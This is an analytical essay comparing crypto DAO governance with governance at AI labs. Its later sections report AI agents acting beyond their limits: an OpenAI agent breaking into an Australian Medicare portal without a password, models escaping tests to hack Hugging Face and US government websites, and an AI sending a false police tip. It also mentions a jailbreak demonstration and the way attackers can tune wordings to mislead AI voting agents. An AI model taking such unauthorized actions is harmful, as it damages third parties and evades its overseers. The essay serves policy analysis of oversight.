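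MetaDAO has also lasted. In *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, Shreves values its token at $57–59 million in April 2026 and counts the project among the few in governance with a sustainable income, because it earns money from trading and doesn't depend on grants.

Token price is a poor measure for decisions about AI. A release that raised revenue and slightly raised the chance of an epidemic might well lift the token's price, because most of the victims would own no tokens. Very large disasters are even harder to price, since a trader who correctly predicted the end of civilization could not collect. A futarchy could use another measure, such as the number of serious incidents, but someone would have to define an incident and count them honestly. Hanson's slogan was to vote on values and bet on beliefs, so a futarchy would still have to settle who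 votes.

### AI systems that vote for their owners

Polosukhin and Buterin have suggested AI delegates, which would spare people from reading proposals. NEAR planned to introduce AI assistants first, then AI delegates, and eventually an AI chief executive.

The biggest trial took place on Arbitrum. According to Shreves, a company called Event Horizon received a grant and a year of delegated voting power to increase participation. It aimed for 2,625 participants but attracted 10 to 15 per proposal, about half a per cent of the target. The company then switched to AI agents, which cast 80 to 90 votes per proposal. At its peak, its platform had more than 200 agents handling over $204 million in delegated votes.

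Arbitrum's members had paid for human participation and had not agreed to let AI agents vote instead. Someone formally challenged the substitution, and the DAO didn't renew the delegation when it expired around September 2025. Shreves blames the lack of permission more than the idea of AI voters, and regards the expiry as governance working properly. That seems right, because the time limit forced a decision that nobody would otherwise have had to make. But the numbers show only how many votes the agents cast, so the main question, whether they voted as their owners would have wanted, remains open.

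Other companies in this business struggled too. x23.ai, which summarized proposals for 29 DAOs, closed in September 2025, saying it wanted work with "healthier unit economics". Few DAOs will pay for tools that benefit all their members equally.

Even good AI agents would not reduce the voting power of large token holders. They might also make a DAO easier to fool. Agents built on the same model may all be misled by the same sentence, whereas people who misread a proposal will misread it in different ways. An attacker can also test wordings on a private copy of the model until one works.

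### Jupiter and Scroll suspend voting

Some projects have paused voting altogether. In June 2025 Jupiter, a large trading service on Solana, suspended its DAO's votes until 2026. DL News' *Solana exchange Jupiter pauses DAO voting amid ‘breakdown in trust’* quotes Kash Dhanda of the Jupiter team as saying, "The current DAO structure isn't working as intended." The Defiant's *Jupiter DAO Pauses Voting After Backlash Over Team's Voting Power* reports that the complaints were about the team's own voting power, and that Jupiter had allocated 20 per cent of all tokens to the team.

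Jupiter's *Jup DAO FAQ [June 2025 Edition]* (2025) explained that redesigning the DAO would be much harder while votes continued. Holders kept receiving staking rewards while voting was paused, including those meant to encourage voting. The team itself announced the pause, which shows more clearly than any count of tokens that the team had effective control.

Voting returned in February 2026. Jupiter had promised its users an annual giveaway of tokens. In its *Proposal*, it asked holders whether to go ahead with the giveaway of 700 million tokens or postpone it indefinitely, along with payments of new tokens to the team. The team promised to abide by the result. It argued that it was fair to ask again because fewer than 29 per cent of current stakers had voted for the giveaway in 2024. About 75 per cent of more than 480 million votes favoured postponement, according to The Defiant's *Jupiter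 Cuts Token Emissions to Zero*.

Many users were furious. One said they had paid over $10,000 in fees in three months, partly because Jupiter had encouraged people to earn the giveaway that way. Others pointed out that only stakers could vote, and that stakers gained from a smaller supply of new tokens while users lost what they had been promised. A chamber of users like Optimism's might have blocked the change, or at least won a compromise such as distributing the tokens over a year, as several people suggested.

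Scroll, another blockchain built on Ethereum, went further. In September 2025 a delegate said its DAO would pause governance after several leaders resigned (The Block, *Scroll DAO to pause governance for redesign after leadership exits, says delegate*, 2025). A week later Scroll said it was "evolving, not disbanding" the DAO, because "DAO processes naturally move slower than the commercial speed of the market". The DAO would report to the Scroll Foundation, which would keep a veto. Until the new structure was ready, the foundation would endorse no new proposals except software upgrades.

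Delegates doubted the diagnosis. One replied that the DAO could hardly have slowed the foundation down, because the foundation already had to approve every proposal. Another compared most DAOs to a company with a board and no executives, where the board has to choose the colour of a button on the website. On this view, DAOs are slow because they ask everybody to make operational decisions, and they could speed up by appointing small teams with a budget and a mandate. Scroll had only just begun to appoint such teams when it stopped.

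The redesigned DAO soon shrank. In 2026 Scroll's *Governance Update* proposed dissolving the Security Council, handing its powers to a multisig called Scroll Admin, and ending four contributor roles, including the two responsible for accountability. The multisig would also control the contracts that count the DAO's votes and delay when those votes take effect. Delegates asked who the signers were, how many had to sign, and why there was no vote. One observed that the post called itself a proposal although "it seems the decisions have already been made".

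Scroll's stated reason was cost, and it did have less to spend. yyctrader reports in *Scroll Moves to Cut Security Council and Trim DAO as Struggles Mount* that deposits had fallen 96 per cent from their peak, to $24 million, and that the network's most important application was leaving. A company in that position would cut committees too. But the case suggests that, whatever its voting formula, a DAO that depends on a founding company for staff and money keeps its powers only while the company can afford them.

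### The public constitution for Claude

AI labs have tried to give the public a say without tokens. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic trains its model, Claude, partly by having an AI compare possible answers against a list of principles that Anthropic calls a constitution. Anthropic's employees had written the list, and the experiment tested what would happen if other people wrote it.

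*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A survey company recruited a sample that matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought a constitution couldn't achieve, leaving 275 statements.

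The software sorted participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. It then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.72. With 95 and 40 per cent, it is 0.38, so a large majority can't easily overrule a minority. The organizers set the cut-off at about 0.723, which gave them 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. People agreed more than one might expect, with a median score of 0.70. Rival statements about putting the common good or individual liberty first both missed the cut-off.

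About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it shouldn't.

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, especially disability. It explained the evidence for the moon landing when asked whether the landing was faked, while the standard model declined to answer. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* found no significant difference in how helpful or harmless people found the models, though Huang and colleagues report a slight preference for the standard model on harmlessness. Neither account directly measures how well the models followed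 their constitutions.

These were test models, and Anthropic did not promise to adopt the result. In March 2024, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reported that the company had added one principle from the experiment to Claude's constitution, telling Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Roughly half of the public's concepts were new to Anthropic, and this is the only one it said it had adopted. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reported that "various external experts" in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped with the 2026 constitution. Although experts may well write better principles, they don't represent the public.

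### OpenAI's democratic inputs

The same year, OpenAI funded ten grants of $100,000 for teams to design democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It said at the outset that the experiments would not bind the company. In a June 2023 pilot, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans which risks from AI worried them most. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* said the answers would inform the tests a model must pass and the criteria for releasing it, which would have been a much more important use of public input than deciding how a chatbot should behave.

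The most substantial follow-up, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), was again about how a chatbot should respond to users, specifically how ChatGPT should handle sensitive requests. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, took part. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its AI should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

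Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the rules. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company acknowledged that it had not asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and that changes to its highest-ranking rules were the least likely to be adopted.

OpenAI has a fair argument for making the final decision itself. Participants judged single conversations, and a rule that looks harmless in one conversation might allow someone to manipulate millions of people. Token holders may have a similar problem, since they rarely have time to think through the consequences of a proposal either. But the reviewers who weighed the risk of manipulation worked for OpenAI, whose product the rules would restrict.

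Both experiments were better at finding out what people want than any token vote in this record. Nobody could buy more influence, and a random sample is hard to bribe because an attacker can't choose who gets invited. A survey company checked participants' identities, which is hard to do in quadratic voting. But participants lacked power, since the labs chose the questions, screened or interpreted the answers, and decided what to do with them. House of Stake's voters are in almost the opposite position, with a formal vote on NEAR's tokens but hardly any say over its AI.

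A lab could give such a panel real but limited authority by committing in advance to adopt any statement that passed a published threshold, unless an outside safety body gave written reasons for refusing. It could also let someone outside the company choose the questions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made such a commitment in these experiments.

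## How centralized AI labs do on the same tests

Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public for advice but kept the decisions. Each company also has a body meant to put the public ahead of investors, and the history of these bodies is the labs' equivalent of a DAO's voting record.

### OpenAI's board and its staff

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. When it needed investors, it created a company under the non-profit's control, so investors could share in the profits but could not choose the directors. The directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity.

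On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

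In a DAO, a founder's defeat in an important vote would be good evidence that power was spread out. Altman lost such a vote at OpenAI, but the result lasted less than a week. The staff and Microsoft had effective control because together they could move most of what made the company valuable elsewhere, much as Steem's users did when they left for Hive.

The staff held the board to account for a decision it had barely explained, but they were not neutral, since many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders still can't tell who was right.

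State officials had more success than the directors in limiting OpenAI. In December 2024 the company announced a plan under which its non-profit would have given up control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control.

Under the structure completed that October, the non-profit owned about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The non-profit can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. These are strong formal powers, but at the time all except one of the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves.

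### Anthropic's trust, its promise and its shares

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trustees' powers without their consent, but did not specify how large. The trust therefore resembles a veto holder in a DAO whom the biggest voters can remove if enough of them agree.

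In the same year, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

The argument is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023. Anthropic could answer that it had hoped rivals and governments would adopt similar rules, and that they hadn't done enough. Even so, an outsider who had relied on the promise learned that it depended on what competitors did. The policy let the board change it after consulting the trust, whereas a change to Arbitrum's constitution needs a public vote and takes about seven weeks.

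Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The first day's trading valued it at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Nobody is likely to take over Anthropic by quietly buying shares, because half of the company would cost about $875 billion at that price. By comparison, Humpy's group won its vote at Compound with tokens worth $33 million.

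A listed company must also publish accounts and can face lawsuits from investors it has misled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A DAO rarely has to disclose risks that frankly to buyers of its token. But securities law protects people who lose money on the shares, and the prospectus gives no rights to people harmed by the technology.

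Going public may also make it harder for a lab to put safety first. Basu reported that Altman was delaying OpenAI's own listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which implies that he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder.

Both labs have offered to share their wealth more widely than their power. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund just before its listing, and that Altman has floated giving the US government 5 per cent of OpenAI. Neither offer would let the public decide when to release a model. In this respect, they resemble crypto tokens that pay their holders but carry no vote.

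### The Medicare breach

The best-documented failure at a lab is OpenAI's Medicare breach, which the company's own staff took almost two months to record. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament at a senator's request.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
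| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into a Medicare statistics portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Australian staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

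OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the agent found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

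OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. The first delay is partly excusable because the security team found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The second is much harder to defend. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His government then took nine days to pass the news to his office.

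The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not realize some of the company's models had broken out of a test until Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced in July that unknown models had hacked it. Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which its models had hacked outside companies, and blamed a contractor's mistake in setting up the tests.

According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI also missed its agents' intrusions into websites of the US Commerce Department and the SEC, and the independent lab Transluce found them. Görgen also cites a New York Times report that employees had warned managers, months before the Hugging Face attack, that new models were not being monitored properly during tests. The managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

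OpenAI had already disclosed the Hugging Face attack and some earlier misbehavior by its models. On 16 September, its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a regular procedure for investigating and disclosing such cases, along with six new reports. The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had emailed Australia about it six days earlier. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases. It had rated two of the latest four "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

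Publishing 19 embarrassing cases is better than hiding them, and few DAOs have investigated themselves so thoroughly. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed an earlier incident involving a German wiki because it considered the behavior similar to examples it had already shared. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

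A centralized lab did have one clear advantage here. OpenAI kept records of what its agents had done, so its staff could identify the agent and tell the portal's owner how it got in. If somebody had run an open-weight model at home and used it against the same portal, the Australian government might never have learned who was responsible.

### The order to suspend Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all customers, three days after Fable 5 went on general sale. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the letter containing the order came from the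 Commerce Department.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the government's security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. By its account, the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. The demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but without the government's evidence nobody outside could check either side's claims.

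This order is the best evidence supporters of decentralized AI have. With one letter and no prior public hearing, the government took a product away from what Anthropic called "hundreds of millions of people". The government had even helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. A company that can switch off a model for everyone can't refuse a lawful order to do so, and a government could use the same power against a model that criticized it.

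If the jailbreak had given people real help with attacks on hospitals, however, the order would look like a success. Anthropic shut off both models within a day, faster than Arbitrum's council froze the Kelp thief's ether. The same order would have achieved very little if Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5.

The problem with the order is how the government used its power. The order affected hundreds of millions of users, yet the government did not state its reasons in the letter. That does poorly by the standards that Madhwal and colleagues apply to a DAO's emergency council. Anthropic did not object to the power itself, and wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

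Token voting would not have protected Fable's users either. An official who wanted to stop Bittensor could write to the three people who hold its keys. Such a letter would be useless only against a system that nobody can stop or repair, such as Tornado Cash's pools.

Like any company's customers, Fable's were free to leave. They could switch to Anthropic's older models or to its competitors, but they couldn't take Fable with them. A government willing to send one such letter can also send it to every lab in the country. That is a good argument for having capable suppliers in several countries, or open-weight models good enough to fall back on, neither of which requires a crypto token.

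### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page safety pact. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company promises four layers of controls:

- It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking that nobody intended.
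- An internal team will check that the monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor will check it again.
- A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

These measures fit the recent failures fairly well, since a working first layer might have caught the Medicare agent within hours. But Görgen points out that the reports go to each company's own board, and that no public authority sees them or can punish a company for breaking the pact. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the pact as voluntary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". The pact has about the same force as an advisory poll in a DAO whose key holders may ignore the result.

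The signers accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Within weeks, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia, Trump's AI task force announced that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional", according to VandeHei and Allen. The rule is sensible, but companies need to know which law it rests on and what the penalty is.

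The government was also pushing the labs to move faster. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) recounts that Trump had threatened them with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. The morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, revealed an investigation into several of the signers. Days later, the chairman joined Trump's task force.

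An attacker who wants a DAO's treasury has to acquire votes, but someone who already controls a government can influence an AI lab without owning any shares, by threatening to prosecute its executives or ban its products. The government knows where to find the lab, which makes the lab easy to regulate but also easy to intimidate.

### The labs and the crypto projects side by side

| Test | OpenAI and Anthropic | Crypto projects |
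|---|---|---|
| Spread of power | A few directors and executives decide. OpenAI's staff and largest investor forced its board to reverse its most important decision | In the median DAO, one delegate holds 41.6 per cent of the delegated votes. Three key holders can change Bittensor's software |
| Accountability | Courts, regulators and shareholders know whom to pursue, but the labs control most of the evidence. Anthropic changed its own promise to pause | Anyone can inspect the votes, but voters are often anonymous. Courts convicted two of Tornado Cash's founders, but the pools kept running |
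| Resistance to capture | Buying control would be enormously expensive. Governments can apply pressure without buying anything | Attackers won votes at Steem, Beanstalk and Compound. The best-protected DAOs usually rely on someone with a veto |
| Ability to stop harm in time | Anthropic disabled two models within a day of an order. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach | Bittensor stopped its chain 35 minutes after a theft began. Arbitrum needed more than two days, and nobody can stop Tornado Cash |
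| Freedom to leave | Customers can change supplier but can't take the model. Medicare had never been a customer | Ethereum Classic and Hive survived as separate blockchains, and Nouns members left with $27 million. Other holders could only sell |

Crypto's clearest advantage is the freedom to leave, although a right to leave with a copy would also make a dangerous AI model impossible to recall. The labs are much easier to sue and much harder to buy. The ability to stop harm varies more within each group than between crypto projects and AI labs. Bittensor and Anthropic both acted quickly because a few people could switch something off. People at OpenAI had the same power but didn't know they needed to use it.

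### What the comparison can't settle

Failures in crypto governance are harder to hide than failures at AI labs. A theft from a DAO appears on a public blockchain, and researchers can count the tokens that each side voted with. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a lab, outsiders usually learn of it only if the lab tells them or a victim notices, so the known failures at labs are a minimum. Crypto has some hidden failures too, since private deals between large holders and threats made in a chat leave no trace on a blockchain.

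Nobody can calculate failure rates from these cases either, because they were included for being large, strange or well documented. A DAO that has quietly funded software for five years attracts little attention. Dividing the number of cases by the available totals would not give a meaningful rate, since most of the organizations on Tally had never had a proposal, and OpenAI published 19 cases after reviewing billions of runs. The lab evidence also comes mostly from two companies and offers little information about Google, Meta or the Chinese labs.

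Most of the crypto failures were also thefts, which have a known amount and a victim who can be repaid. An attacker could take no more from Beanstalk than it held. The harm from losing control of a powerful AI system might have no such limit, and there might be no way to compensate the victims. The crypto cases are therefore good evidence about who votes, who can buy a majority and how long a group takes to act, but weak evidence about whether the same group could recognize a dangerous model. The labs haven't been fully tested on this either, because none of the incidents described here came close to a catastrophe.

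### Courts, regulators and competitors

Several of the most useful checks on both crypto projects and AI labs came from outside the institution. Two attorneys general kept OpenAI's non-profit in charge. A New York court made a named company responsible for Arbitrum's frozen ether. Parliament brought the Medicare emails to light, and Hugging Face and Transluce caught what OpenAI had missed. Outside checks like these can be used whether a lab's board or a token vote makes the decisions.

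Legislators could strengthen the checks on AI labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a joint body to set standards for testing and incident reports. Austin notes that they modelled it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. But FINRA works, hequalifies, because a government agency, the SEC, oversees it. The planned body has no government overseer. Voters would probably accept one, since a poll Austin cites found that 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development.

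Competition is a weaker safeguard. It gave Fable's customers alternatives, and it gives rivals a reason to expose one another's mistakes. But it also leads labs to set release schedules, and OpenAI's managers reportedly cited theirs as the reason for rushing the tests.

Even a modest law would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach sooner. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027. If it had already required labs to report a breach within three days of finding it, OpenAI would have had to tell the government by 15 August, 26 days before it sent its email. The law would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner. For that, someone outside the company would need the right to inspect its monitoring while the agents were running.
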